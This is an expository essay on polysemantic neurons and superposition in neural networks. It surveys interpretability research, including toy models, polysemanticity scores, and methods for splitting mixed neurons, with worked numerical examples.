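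A costume, a spider and a row of black letters are unrelated in shape and colour, so a definition based on appearance would make neuron 244 severely polysemantic. In its announcement of the work, OpenAI instead calls such neurons "multi-faceted", meaning they respond to distinct cases of one theme. CLIP's training explains this grouping, since captions for pictures of spiders and of Spider-Man often share a word. A network that isn't trained to connect images with text would be much less likely to group them.

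If any association is enough to make concepts related, almost any concepts share a theme. Spiders and Spider-Man share a name, but one is an animal and the other is a comic-book character, so a neuron that activates for both can't show on its own whether a picture contains a real spider. One could at least check whether the neuron also activates for scorpions, which would suggest arachnids, or for other superheroes, which would suggest comics. If it activates for neither, the link is probably the name.

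### Meanings that change with the data

In these three cases the observer can see the odd inputs and has to explain them, but in other cases they don't show up in the collection of inputs being examined. *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Tolga Bolukbasi and colleagues, 2021) describes this problem in an early language model. For each neuron, the study looked at the sentences that activated it most strongly in several collections of text. The top sentences from one collection often shared a clear pattern, but the same neuron's top sentences from another collection could share a different one.

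Suppose a neuron's activation reaches 10 for cat faces and 9 for car fronts. If a collection contains at least 15 cat faces that score above 9, the 15 images that activate the neuron most will all show cats, and raters will call it a cat neuron. If we remove the cats, raters will call it a car neuron instead. Each label would look right to someone who saw only one of the collections.

The switch shows that a label based on a neuron's top images holds only for the dataset those images came from. A neuron that looks monosemantic may have other triggers that the dataset doesn't contain. But the switch doesn't show that the neuron is polysemantic, because a V-shape detector would behave the same way, with one broad meaning that looks like two narrow ones.

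Neuroscientists have the same difficulty with living cells. In Harvard Gazette's *Kempner researchers harness generative AI to reveal what neurons ‘want’*, Binxu Wang warns that calling a cell a "cat neuron" can be misleading, because researchers chose the test pictures using their intuitions. She and Carlos Ponce instead used the cell's responses to guide a generative AI in producing pictures. This method depends less on a fixed set of pictures, although the generator still limits which ones can appear.

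### Mixed in what sense

Two researchers who agree on all the data about a neuron can still disagree about whether it is polysemantic, because they are looking at different parts of its behaviour.

Whether a neuron counts as polysemantic depends partly on the activation threshold, so a percentage of polysemantic neurons means little unless the threshold is stated. Cammarata describes a language-model neuron for the *Titanic* that also activates weakly for other voyages and steam engines, and a neuron for Donald Trump that also activates weakly for MAGA hats and people around him. A high threshold would leave only the ship and the president. In his experience, a lower threshold mostly adds related topics, but Goh and colleagues reported that some CLIP neurons respond to distinctly different things at medium and strong activations.

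The two poles of a gated neuron, such as the "again" neuron in OLMo-7B, can also differ. In a ReLU neuron, negative values never reach the next layer, but Cammarata found during the work on CLIP that these values are often interpretable before the ReLU. Round shapes, for example, lower the value of neuron 4e:55 before the ReLU.

Whether a neuron counts as polysemantic also depends on whether we describe the inputs that activate it or the effect of its output. Some texts that activate the *Titanic* neuron contain nothing about the ship before the activation, but Cammarata found that the next word in these texts is often "boat". His tool classified the context using only the preceding words, so it counted these cases as unrelated even though they have a common output.

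A transformer neuron has only one output vector, so it always writes along the same line, whatever its input. It can still be polysemantic, because that vector can make several unrelated words more likely, and later layers may use it differently in different contexts. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), the technical companion to Cammarata's essay, therefore studies which earlier neurons drive a neuron and which later ones use its output, and treats the similarity of the activating texts as secondary.

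### Scoring polysemanticity

Researchers can't examine thousands of neurons by hand, so they compare them using polysemanticity scores. To compute most of these scores, they take the inputs that activate a neuron most strongly, convert them to embeddings with a model such as CLIP, and measure how far apart the embeddings are.

Dreyer, Berend and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens*, first define a neuron's clarity. For n examples with embeddings v₁, … vₙ, it is the average cosine similarity over all pairs:

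clarity = (1 / n(n − 1)) × sum of cos(vᵢ, vⱼ) over all i ≠ j

To measure polysemanticity, they sort the examples into two clusters, add up the embeddings in each to get the vectors s₁ and s₂, and subtract the clarity of these two vectors from 1. With only one pair left to compare, the score becomes

polysemanticity = 1 − cos(s₁, s₂)

It is 0 if both clusters point in the same direction and 1 if they are at right angles.

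The images that most strongly activate a neuron might be half cat faces and half car fronts, all with a V shape. An embedding of these images could have three dimensions, for "cat", "car" and "V shape". The weight it gives to the V shape depends on how the embedding model was trained, not on the neuron.

| Weight on the V shape | Cat images | Car images | Cosine | Polysemanticity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
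| none | (1, 0, 0) | (0, 1, 0) | 0 | 1 |
| moderate | (0.8, 0, 0.6) | (0, 0.8, 0.6) | 0.36 | 0.64 |
| high | (0.6, 0, 0.8) | (0, 0.6, 0.8) | 0.64 | 0.36 |

The neuron and the images are the same in every row. The score mostly reflects whether the embedding model places cats and cars close together, so an embedding that groups pictures by the objects in them will make a V-shape detector look polysemantic. Cluster size doesn't affect the score, because cosine similarity doesn't depend on vector length. If the clustering puts one odd image in one group and the other 29 in another, that image counts as much as half of the examples would.

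Dreyer and colleagues acknowledge part of this problem. They note that clarity can be low for a very abstract concept whose examples look unrelated at first glance, and that zebra stripes and a striped fish may be close in the embedding but play different roles in a network. They also describe a case much like the cats and cars, in which a ResNet-50 had learned a mop-like texture that it used to recognise both mops and the Komondor, a dog with a white, corded coat. They call this an abstract concept shared across classes, though someone with only the class names "dog" and "mop" might have called it polysemantic.

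Gupta and Kumar (2025), in *Disentangling Polysemantic Neurons with a Null-Calibrated Polysemanticity Index and Causal Patch Interventions*, try to rule out patterns that arise by chance. They take the 50 image patches that activate a neuron most strongly, embed them with CLIP, sort them into two to five clusters and calculate three numbers:

- S measures how compact and well separated the clusters are.
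- Q measures how well the clusters match the class labels of the images.
- D measures how clearly CLIP can name each cluster. It is the gap between the best-fitting text and the runner-up, averaged over the clusters.

They then compare each number with its values on randomised data. A number z standard deviations above the random average gets a calibrated value of 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ), which is 0.5 at chance level. The index is the product of the three calibrated values. It is 0.5³, or 0.125, for a neuron at chance level on all three numbers, and about 0.68 for one that is two standard deviations above chance on each.

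The calibration, as Gupta and Kumar describe it, has a serious flaw. They randomise the data for S by rotating all the embeddings together. A rotation leaves every distance unchanged, so the clusters stay equally separate and S should distinguish real neurons from randomised ones no better than chance. Yet they report that S distinguishes them perfectly. Either the procedure they ran differs from the one they describe, or something other than cluster structure produces the result.

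The rankings are also unstable. When Gupta and Kumar used 40 patches instead of 50, the rank correlation with the original ranking was about 0.42, and replacing CLIP's text encoder with another gave a correlation of about 0.21 for D. They acknowledge that distinctness depends on the model used to measure it.

The main finding for ResNet-50 is that neurons in the last group of layers score much higher than those in the group before. This may be partly due to how the index is defined. Neurons in late layers often respond to whole objects or their parts, which match class labels and have common names, while earlier ones respond to textures, which less often have either a matching label or a common name. The cat and car neuron would probably score high on all three components whether or not a V shape unites cats and cars, because they form separate clusters, belong to different classes and are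 easy to name.

For ten high-scoring neurons, Gupta and Kumar also replaced the most active patch of an image with patches from elsewhere. A patch from the same cluster raised the activation, while one from the neuron's other cluster lowered it. If a neuron responded to a shape shared by both clusters, we might expect patches from either to raise the activation. The drop is some evidence against a shared feature in these ten neurons, though a patch that fits badly into its new surroundings could also cause it.

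### The neuron or the observer

Cammarata argues that calling a neuron polysemantic is often a claim about the observer, who doesn't yet have a good explanation for it. A comment under the blog post *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* illustrates this with a neuron whose activation rises both when a system gets warmer and when two separate gases mix. Someone who didn't know about entropy, which increases in both cases, would conclude that the neuron was polysemantic.

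Tigges and colleagues similarly argue that whether a neuron counts as polysemantic can depend on what one considers a single concept. The "pr" neuron makes this hard to dispute. But only two of the five causes of polysemanticity that Cammarata lists, bad tools and bad explanations, lie with the observer. The other three are properties of the network: poor learning, superposition, and recursive generalization, his term for a neuron that branches into related meanings as it grows.

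Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, objects that Cammarata defines a single meaning too loosely and that several of Cammarata's examples still look polysemantic. This is the best reply, because under a loose enough definition any neuron would count as having a single meaning. An observer who sees the examples first and then chooses between shape, theme, spelling and the next word will often find one that seems to fit.

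A simple control would show how often people or models find a common theme in unrelated examples. Researchers could make fake neurons by mixing the top examples of two randomly chosen neurons, then ask the people or models that label real neurons to name the common theme. If they find one for half of the fakes, finding one for most real neurons is much less impressive. The proposed theme should also predict activations on new inputs, as "V shape" did for the pool table.

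If the standard for a good description is fixed in advance, the observer no longer decides whether a neuron meets it. Some neurons will probably fail any reasonable standard. Tigges and colleagues write that some are "genuinely polysemantic".

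## Why a neuron comes to respond to several things

If some neurons do respond to unrelated inputs, the standard explanation is superposition, in which a network stores more features than a layer has dimensions by using directions that overlap. Researchers often use "superposition" and "polysemanticity" interchangeably, but superposition is one hypothesis about what causes polysemanticity, the observation that a neuron responds to unrelated inputs. Such neurons can also arise in a layer with enough dimensions to give every feature its own.

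The remedy depends on the cause. If the feature directions are only misaligned with the neurons, a rotation will separate the features. If the layer is in superposition, it needs a method that can extract more features than there are neurons. If a neuron's meaning has broadened to include a related one, a better description may be enough.

### Two features in one number

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, trained very small networks to compress a list of features and rebuild it:

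h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

Here x is a list of n feature values and h is a shorter list of m numbers. Each feature has a column in the matrix W, which is the direction along which the network stores it. The network uses the same directions to read the features back. In the artificial data, each feature is 0 with probability S, its sparsity, and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. Training adjusts W and b to reduce the loss, a measure of the total error:

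L = sum of Iᵢ(xᵢ − x′ᵢ)² over all features and inputs

The weight Iᵢ is the importance of feature i.

In the smallest interesting case, a network stores two features in one number. Suppose x₁ is 1 if an image shows a cat and 0 otherwise, and x₂ is 1 if it shows a car and 0 otherwise. Each is 1 with probability 0.05, independently of the other. The network stores h = x₁ − x₂ and reads the features back as ReLU(h) and ReLU(−h).

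| Image | Probability | h | Read back | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.9025 | 0 | 0, 0 | 0 |
| Cat only | 0.0475 | 1 | 1, 0 | 0 |
| Car only | 0.0475 | −1 | 0, 1 | 0 |
| Both | 0.0025 | 0 | 0, 0 | 2 |

The expected error from sharing is 0.0025 × 2 = 0.005. Storing only the cat and always guessing the mean, 0.05, for the car gives an expected error of 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.0475, more than nine times as large. For a general probability p, the expected error is 2p² with sharing and p(1 − p) with one feature dropped, so sharing is better only when p is below 1/3. The threshold depends on the data. With values spread evenly between 0 and 1, as in the original experiments, it rises to 4/7, because an image with both features then produces a smaller error on average.

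The reduction in error depends on the ReLU. Without it, the best readings are h/2 + 0.05 for the cat and −h/2 + 0.05 for the car, and their expected error is 0.0475, the same as for dropping a feature. Elhage and colleagues point out that a purely linear model never gains by representing more features than it has dimensions.

The best choice also depends on how important each feature is. If errors about cars count I times as much as errors about cats, sharing the dimension gives a loss of 0.0025 × (1 + I), and dropping the less important feature gives a loss of 0.0475 times its importance. Sharing is then best for any I between 1/18 and 18. Below that range the network should ignore cars, and above it the network should give cars the whole dimension. Elhage and colleagues found abrupt switches of this kind both in calculations and in trained networks.

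They also trained networks with 20 features of decreasing importance and five dimensions. When the features were always present, the networks represented only the five most important. As the features became sparser, the less important ones began to share dimensions, at first in opposite pairs like the cat and the car. Five equally important features in two dimensions, each present 5 per cent of the time, formed a regular pentagon. A pentagon's five directions cannot all lie on two axes, so no rotation gives each feature its own unit.

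These networks show that superposition can arise in training, but they don't show how common it is in practice. Elhage and colleagues say it is very unclear what generalises to real networks. Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, note that researchers have mostly studied superposition with sparse, uncorrelated features, which are rare in real data.

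The calculation for cats and cars also depends on their correlation. If they never appear in the same image, sharing causes no loss, but if 3 per cent of images show both, the loss is 0.06 and dropping one is better. Superposition therefore favours features that rarely occur together, even if they are related. For example, "Monday" and "Tuesday" can't both be the current word, so they could share a dimension with very little loss.

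### How features compete for room

Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues (2022), in *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks*, treat the dimensions of a layer as a budget. The capacity of feature i is the fraction of a dimension it receives:

Cᵢ = (Wᵢ · Wᵢ)² / sum of (Wᵢ · Wⱼ)² over all features j

A feature at right angles to all the others has a capacity of 1. The cat and car features have 1/2 each, and each feature at a corner of the pentagon has 2/5. The capacities can't add up to more than the number of dimensions.

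Training should move capacity to wherever it reduces the loss most. If giving a feature more capacity has diminishing returns, several features each end up with a fraction of a dimension. If the returns increase instead, every feature gets a whole dimension or nothing, and superposition doesn't occur.

Scherlis and colleagues solved this exactly for a small network whose neurons square their inputs. Its task is to compute a sum of squared features, each weighted by an importance vᵢ. The answer depends on the kurtosis k, which is high for a feature that is usually near zero but occasionally very large:

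Cᵢ = (k − 1)/(k − 3) × vᵢ/λ − 2/(k − 3), with values below 0 set to 0 and values above 1 set to 1

The number λ is the marginal benefit that more capacity must bring for a feature to receive it, and it is set so that the capacities fit the available dimensions. The formula applies when k is above 3, the kurtosis of a normal distribution. When k is 3 or lower, no feature gets a fraction of a dimension.

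For example, a network might have two dimensions in which to represent four features, with importances of 10, 1, 1 and 0.05. If each feature is non-zero one time in twenty, always with the same magnitude and a random sign, then k is 20 and λ is about 1.81. The most important feature gets a full dimension, the next two get half a dimension each, and the last gets none. If the features were normally distributed instead, one of the two features with importance 1 would get a full dimension and the other would get none.

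The theory of superposition predicts that the most important features get dedicated neurons and less important features share neurons. Finding many neurons that each respond to a single common concept is therefore not evidence against the theory.

### Evidence from language models

Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, looked for this pattern in seven Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters (adjustable numbers). They used sparse probes, which are simple classifiers that predict a property of the text from at most k neurons. If a probe is accurate with k = 1, a single neuron carries most of the information about the property, but if it needs several neurons, the information is in a combination of them. They tested more than 100 properties, such as a file's programming language and a person's occupation.

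In the early layers, they found that combinations of neurons represent phrases. For example, the model represents "social security" through several neurons that each also activate on many unrelated phrases. Such a code can distinguish many phrases because each phrase can use a different combination of neurons. With 100 neurons, there are 161,700 different groups of three. Different phrases rarely interfere because usually only one phrase ends at a given word.

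The weights also suggested superposition in the early layers. In toy models, superposition occurs alongside large input weights and negative constants, which suppress weak interference, and Gurnee and colleagues found this combination mainly in the first quarter of the MLP layers. In the middle layers, single neurons seemed to represent broader properties, such as whether the text is Python code. The researchers wrote "seemingly" because showing that a neuron responds to nothing else would require checking all possible text.

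The "social security" result is the more direct evidence, because the weight pattern is evidence of superposition only if real networks resemble the toy ones. Neither result shows how many features a layer has. Some apparent overlap comes simply from words that have several meanings. A neuron that activates for both lenders and riversides may only be responding to the word "bank". In *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?*, Ait Hou and Hwa (2026) tested for this in models with 110 million to 70 billion parameters and found that activations overlapped more for the same word with different meanings than for different words with the same meaning. Standard measures of superposition would attribute the "bank" overlap to compressed concepts.

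*Neurons Speak in Ranges* (2025) uses an even looser measure, counting a neuron as polysemantic if it is among the 30 per cent most active for more than one class of text. In GPT-2, the two classes of the IMDB dataset, positive and negative film reviews, shared over 60 per cent of these neurons. But a neuron that responds to films in general would be active for both classes.

Researchers at Anthropic tried an intervention in *Softmax Linear Units* (2022). They replaced the usual activation function with one called SoLU, which multiplies each neuron's value by its softmax share of the layer:

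SoLU(x) = x × softmax(x)

In a layer of four neurons, the SoLU activation function turns the values (4, 0, 0, 0) into about (3.8, 0, 0, 0), and (1, 1, 1, 1) into (0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25). It mostly preserves a signal on one neuron but weakens the same total spread over four, which discourages overlapping codes. Raters who didn't know which network a neuron came from found more neurons interpretable in the SoLU models.

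However, maintaining performance required an extra step that rescales the layer's activations. This step can amplify weak, spread-out signals, and some evidence suggested that features had survived in these signals in a form that was even harder to read. The experiment shows that the activation function affects how readable neurons are. It also gives a reason to be careful with counts of clean neurons, since the remaining features could be in small activations that a quick inspection misses.

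### Mixtures in a layer with room to spare

In case B, two neurons carried the sum and the difference of shape and colour, so both looked mixed although there were as many neurons as properties. *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* (2026) attributes polysemanticity in general to this freedom to choose different axes. One of its examples is a neuron in ResNet-50 that responds to both lipstick and wild boars. If rotation is the cause, other neurons in the layer should combine lipstick and boars in different proportions, so that one weighted sum of the neurons isolates lipstick and another isolates boars.

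The paper concedes that nonlinear activation functions encourage features to line up with neurons. This pressure can be weak when features are sparse, because a misaligned pair causes trouble mainly when both are present. A rotated set of axes can also be useful. To multiply two quantities x and y, for example, a network can use the identity

xy = (x + y)²/4 − (x − y)²/4

and approximate each square with a few ReLU neurons. Someone who varies x and y separately will find neurons that respond to both, but x + y and x − y are exactly the quantities the calculation needs.

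A neuron could also represent different things with different levels of activation. Let h = x₁ + 2x₂, where both features are either 0 or 1. The four combinations give 0, 1, 2 and 3, so each value of h identifies both features. Reading them is harder because it takes several ReLU terms: x₂ = ReLU(h − 1) − ReLU(h − 2) and x₁ = ReLU(h) − 2ReLU(h − 1) + 2ReLU(h − 2). The code is also fragile, because an error of 1 in h can turn one feature into the other. Elhage and colleagues expect such nonlinear codes to be inefficient for neural networks, but they may account for some neurons whose meaning changes between medium and strong activations.

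Features can also end up sharing a neuron by accident. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) describes work by Lecomte and colleagues on networks with at least as many neurons as features. The random weights at the start of training give each feature a slightly stronger connection to one neuron than to the others. If training also penalises spreading a feature over many neurons, the feature tends to settle on the neuron it was most strongly connected to. Two features that settle on the same neuron can stay there even though other neurons are free. Lecomte and colleagues proved this for simplified networks and also observed it in trained ones.

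Such accidents happen even when neurons far outnumber features. With 256 features and 4,096 neurons, there are 32,640 pairs of features, and each pair has a 1 in 4,096 chance of landing on the same neuron. On average, about 8 pairs will share a neuron, although at least 15 out of every 16 neurons receive no feature. Some of these pairs may not last through training. If both features push the neuron's value up, later layers can't distinguish them, so separating them can reduce the training loss. If they push in opposite directions, like the cat and the car, there is little to correct.

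### Meanings that grow out of each other

Cammarata attributes most of the remaining mixtures to recursive generalization, in which a neuron branches into related meanings during training and the new branches can branch again. In his example, a neuron detected "iy", then also "diy", and finally "do it yourself". The neuron would already be partly active for "diy" because it contains "iy", and "do it yourself" means the same as "diy". The mixture seems arbitrary without the middle step, since "do it yourself" doesn't contain "iy".

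*推翻一切！Nick Cammarata 万字长文宣告，AI 不是黑箱，99% 神经元清晰可见* (高, 2026), a Chinese news report on the essay, describes a longer chain, in which a neuron for rapeseed flowers comes to respond to other yellow things, round things, dogs in fields of flowers and eventually broccoli. Chains like this are easy to find in hindsight. Rapeseed and broccoli could also be connected in one step, because they belong to the same genus. The explanation is much more convincing if records from training show the intermediate meanings appearing in the right order. Cammarata reports seeing such growth wherever he has looked, including in the least readable neurons of a retrained InceptionV1.

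Cammarata's main experiment was on the last layer of InceptionV1, where he and his colleagues had originally found almost no interpretable neurons. He made the kind of architectural changes that are designed to help deep layers learn, but kept the model's size and the training data the same. He says that 99 to 100 per cent of the neurons in that layer are easy to interpret in the new version. The number of neurons was about the same, so if a shortage of neurons had been enough to cause the mixtures, the mixtures should have remained. He concludes that the old architecture had simply learned badly.

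This is evidence against a simple shortage, but it doesn't rule out superposition. Scherlis and colleagues found that the architecture affects how much features share, and the SoLU experiment changed how readable neurons were without adding any. Modern training techniques don't always help either. Bau and colleagues found fewer concept detectors in AlexNet after adding batch normalisation. Cammarata also changed his tools between the two assessments, so an informative comparison would need to assess the old and new architectures with the same tools and by the same standard.

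In another experiment, described by 高, Cammarata cut layer 3b of InceptionV1 from 480 neurons to 10 and retrained the network from scratch. The 10 neurons were interpretable but broader. One neuron for curves and rings replaced ten detectors for curves at different angles, and two neurons covered various kinds of circle. This result counts against the idea that networks respond to a shortage of neurons by packing unrelated things together.

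However, the toy model doesn't predict that neurons will mix features in every such case. When features are common, it represents the most important ones and drops the rest. Curves at different angles are also related, so one detector for all of them may preserve most of the information later layers use. A stronger test would reduce the number of neurons in a layer whose features are rare and independent of each other, then check how many of those features later layers can still use.

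Cammarata also rejects the original evidence for superposition. In 2019 he and Chris Olah found a circuit in InceptionV1 in which a car feature seemed to spread into a group of dog neurons in the next layer. They took this to mean that the network was storing the car feature there for later neurons to recover. He now reports that no later neuron reads that combination. The supposed dog neurons reportedly detect symmetrical objects that face the camera, whether cars or dogs. This is a serious objection to the example, because a feature that no later neuron recovers hasn't been usefully stored, but it doesn't affect the results from toy networks and language models.

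Goodfire published the essay itself, presenting it as an informal "working hypothesis". The company sells interpretability products, so it has a commercial interest in networks being readable, and IBTimes UK reports that it was valued at $1.25 billion in February 2026. Anthropic also published *Toy Models of Superposition* on its own site, but included code that lets others repeat some of the experiments. Goodfire lets readers browse the retrained InceptionV1, so they can at least check the labels.

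### Telling the causes apart

A list of the inputs that activate a neuron can't show why they are together, but each cause leaves other traces.

| Cause | What should share a neuron | What to look for |
|---|---|---|
| Superposition | features that rarely occur together | more recoverable features than the layer has dimensions |
| Rotation | features that one calculation uses, or an arbitrary mixture | a rotation that gives every feature its own unit |
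| Nonlinear code | features stored at different levels of activation | a change of meaning as the activation rises |
| Chance collision | features that happened to start on the same neuron | mixtures in a layer with unused neurons, and different ones in each training run |
| Recursive generalization | features that a chain of similarities connects | intermediate meanings that appear in order during training |

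The decisive evidence for superposition is the number of features a layer represents. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* also points out that one cannot tell from a set of neuron labels how many features a layer holds or how their directions are arranged. To show superposition, one would have to recover more features than the layer has dimensions, using a reading method fixed in advance, and show that the features vary separately. Otherwise "car", "red car" and "parked car" could count as three features when the network represents only two or three simpler properties.

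To separate superposition and chance from recursive generalization, researchers could train the same network several times from different random weights. Cammarata describes superposition as folding features together in one of many almost equally good ways, so the groupings carry almost no information. The same unrelated pairs should therefore rarely recur across runs. If cats and cars share a neuron in run after run, a real similarity such as the V shape is a better explanation. Features that seldom occur together may also pair up repeatedly because sharing a neuron causes little interference between them, so researchers should compare a recurring pair with other pairs that occur together just as rarely.

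Records from each training run would also show the order in which a neuron acquired its meanings. A collision joins two features from early in training, whereas generalization starts with one meaning and adds linked ones later. The best test of a proposed chain of meanings is to predict its next branch from an early stage of training and then check whether that branch appears.

### Readable neurons and the residual stream

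Even if almost every neuron had one clear meaning, superposition could still occur elsewhere in the network. The residual stream of a language model is a likely place, because it has no privileged axes and usually has far fewer dimensions than the model has neurons. Llama 3.1 8B has 32 layers of 14,336 neurons, or 458,752 in all, which write to a residual stream of 4,096 dimensions. At most 4,096 of their output vectors can be at right angles to one another, so if more than 4,096 neurons carry separate features that later layers read, those features must be in superposition in the stream. This would be more likely if most neurons had one clear meaning.

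The toy model resembles this part of the network more closely than it resembles a layer of neurons, because h doesn't pass through an activation function. Sharing also does little harm when activity is sparse, and Tigges and colleagues found that switching off a language model's weaker neuron activations does only modest damage.

Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, studied what neurons in Llama 3.1 8B add to the residual stream. In the cases they sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1 per cent of the time or less. One neuron promotes "John" in text about the password-cracking program John the Ripper and in text about who wrote a Gospel, so unrelated inputs lead to the same output. These results are good evidence that individual neurons' contributions are readable, but contributions from different neurons can still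 overlap once the stream adds them together.

Audits that count a neuron's positive and negative poles separately can miss superposition inside the neuron. For example, if x₁ represents cats and x₂ represents cars, the unit h = x₁ − x₂ stores both features in one dimension, but an audit would count two poles that each respond to one feature. To detect overlap in the residual stream, researchers could increase one neuron's output and measure whether later neurons that respond to unrelated features also change.

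## Replacing neurons with directions that carry one concept

In case B, where the two neurons carry the sum and the difference of shape and colour, neither neuron has a good label, but two weighted combinations of them do. Many researchers have responded to mixed neurons by looking for combinations of this kind, called directions, that each carry one concept, instead of treating the neuron as the unit of meaning. The right combinations in case B follow from the definitions of the neurons, but in a trained network researchers have to find them, using either human-labelled examples or the activations alone.

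### Directions learned from labelled examples

A layer usually has far fewer filters than there are concepts in a complex scene, so some concepts probably have to be spread over several filters. Fong and Vedaldi (2018), in *Net2Vec*, made this argument and then measured the spread. They used the Broden images and the thresholded regions from Network Dissection. Instead of picking the best filter for each concept, they learned a weight for every filter in the layer:

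M = σ(w₁m₁ + w₂m₂ + … + wₖmₖ), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

Each m is 1 inside that filter's region and 0 elsewhere. A pixel counts as part of the concept if M is above 1/2, which happens when the weighted sum is positive. A single filter is the special case in which one weight is 1 and the rest are 0.

On held-out images, combinations of filters did better on average than the best single filter, and up to four times better for some colours. In the last convolutional layer of AlexNet, which has 256 filters, combinations matched the labelled pixels best with about 8 filters for materials and object parts, 16 for whole objects and 128 for colours. For detecting only whether a concept occurred somewhere in an image, using more than 50 filters helped little for most kinds of concept.

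The threshold may explain some of the advantage in the pixel task, because several filters can cover a large concept, such as a ceiling, that a single filter can't. The second task used average activations without a threshold, so it is better evidence that concepts are spread across filters. Even in that task, a classifier for "lamp" may gain accuracy from filters that detect bedside tables.

A successful classifier shows that a layer contains information about a concept, but the network may not use that information. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, proposed a test of use called TCAV. The user collects examples of a concept, such as pictures of striped things, along with random pictures, and trains a linear classifier to distinguish their activations. The concept activation vector (CAV), v, is the direction at right angles to the classifier's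 boundary. If h(a) is the network's score for a class, given the layer's activations a, the sensitivity of the class to the concept is the rate at which h changes as a moves along v:

S = limit of [h(a + εv) − h(a)] / ε as ε approaches 0 = ∇h(a) · v

Here ∇h(a) lists how fast the score changes with each neuron's activation. The TCAV score is the share of images in the class for which S is positive.

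In case B, suppose a later layer computes the class score h = 2c − s, so that red figures score higher and squares score lower. In terms of the two neurons, h = (a₁ − 3a₂)/√2. A classifier trained to tell the two red figures from the two blue ones yields v = (1, −1)/√2. The sensitivity to "red" is then

S = (1/√2)(1/√2) + (−3/√2)(−1/√2) = 0.5 + 1.5 = 2

This is the weight of colour in h. The direction for "square" is (1, 1)/√2, and the same calculation gives −1. Neither number is obvious from the weights on the neurons, which are 0.71 and −2.12.

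The TCAV score is 1 for "red" and 0 for "square", because S is the same for every image. The score for "red" would still be 1 if the weight of colour were 0.02, since only the sign of S counts. In a nonlinear network, the TCAV score can fall between 0 and 1. With h = c(1 − 2s), more red raises h for a circle and lowers it for a square, so a class with three circles and one square has a TCAV score of 0.75 for "red". Kim and colleagues found that, in two widely used image classifiers, red mattered for fire engines, stripes for zebras and Siberian huskies for dogsleds.

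Any set of pictures, even a random one, produces some direction. To screen out meaningless directions, Kim and colleagues retrain the classifier, typically 500 times, with different random pictures, and accept a concept only if its TCAV scores differ significantly from 0.5. This doesn't protect against biased examples. If every red figure in the examples is a square and every blue one is a circle, the classifier in case B separates (1.41, 0) from (0, 0), and the supposed direction for "red" is (1, 0), which is the mixed first neuron. Comparing red squares with blue squares would have given the right direction. Kim and colleagues do something similar in their relative CAVs, using dotted and meshed textures instead of random pictures as counterexamples for "striped".

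### Splitting one mixed neuron

These methods can only find concepts that someone has collected examples of. Other methods need no labels, because they start with a mixed neuron and try to separate the inputs that activate it.

In *Disentangling Neuron Representations with Concept Vectors*, O'Mahony, Andrearczyk and colleagues (2023) took the 100 images that most strongly activated a neuron in Inception V3, a successor to InceptionV1. They clustered the images by the activations of all 2,048 neurons in the layer, then removed outliers and clusters with fewer than five images. They averaged the activations in each remaining cluster and scaled the result to length 1 to get a concept vector. Neuron 35 responded to apples and to sports scenes, and the method produced one vector for each. The method dropped a third group, of net-like patterns, because it had too few images.

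Eight people, three of them experts, then looked at images that scored highly on the vectors. They always spotted the image that came from a different vector, and they agreed with the proposed labels 97 per cent of the time. The images in each cluster therefore had a clear theme, but the number of themes depended on how far apart two clusters had to be. For neuron 1, which responded to underwater scenes, changing this distance gave either one vector or separate vectors for general scenes and scuba divers. O'Mahony and colleagues also report that the images lie much closer to their concept vector than to the neuron's axis, as expected, since the vector is an average of the same images.

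Clustering by the whole layer can also separate images for reasons that have nothing to do with the neuron. Dreyer, Purelku and colleagues (2024), in *PURE*, give the example of a ResNet neuron that responds to vegetation on the horizon. Its top images differ in whether they also contain aeroplanes or boats, which affects other neurons in the layer. PURE therefore clusters the images by what drove the neuron in question. For each neuron i in the layer before, it calculates

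Rᵢ = Aᵢ × ∂Aₖ/∂Aᵢ

where Aᵢ is that neuron's activation and ∂Aₖ/∂Aᵢ is the rate at which it changes the activation of the neuron under study, k. For an active ReLU neuron fed directly by the previous layer, this is simply the weight times the activation. Images with similar lists of R go into the same cluster, and each cluster defines a "virtual" neuron. The ResNet-50 neuron that responds to lipstick and wild boars split in this way.

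PURE's groups were more distinct than those from activation-based clustering, as measured by distances between CLIP embeddings. But PURE fixed the number of clusters in advance, usually at two, so it would also split neurons that had only one meaning. Neurons in the previous layer may also be polysemantic, in which case two different-looking sets of inputs could carry the same property.

PURE leaves the network unchanged and only sorts its inputs. *DUNE* (Bağcı, Schiele and colleagues, 2026) replaces the neuron with several subunits and divides its weights among them. Like PURE, it clusters the inputs that activate a neuron most strongly by the contributions from the previous layer, but its algorithm chooses the number of clusters. Each incoming weight goes to the subunit whose cluster relies on it clearly more than the others do. If several subunits rely on it about equally, they share it.

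Suppose a neuron has three inputs and the method finds a cluster of cats and a cluster of cars:

| Input | Original weight | Cat subunit | Car subunit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fur | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Headlights | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| V-shaped edge | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

For a picture in which fur and the edge each have an activation of 1 and headlights have 0, the cat subunit outputs 2.5 and the car subunit outputs 0.5. Their sum is 3, the original neuron's value before its activation function. The constant b is divided in the same way, so the sum matches the original value for every input and the network's predictions don't change.

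If the V-shaped edge had a weight of 10, it would dominate the contributions for both cats and cars. The method might then find a single cluster and not split the neuron, which would be correct if the neuron detects a V. I would like to see what the method does with neuron 4e:55.

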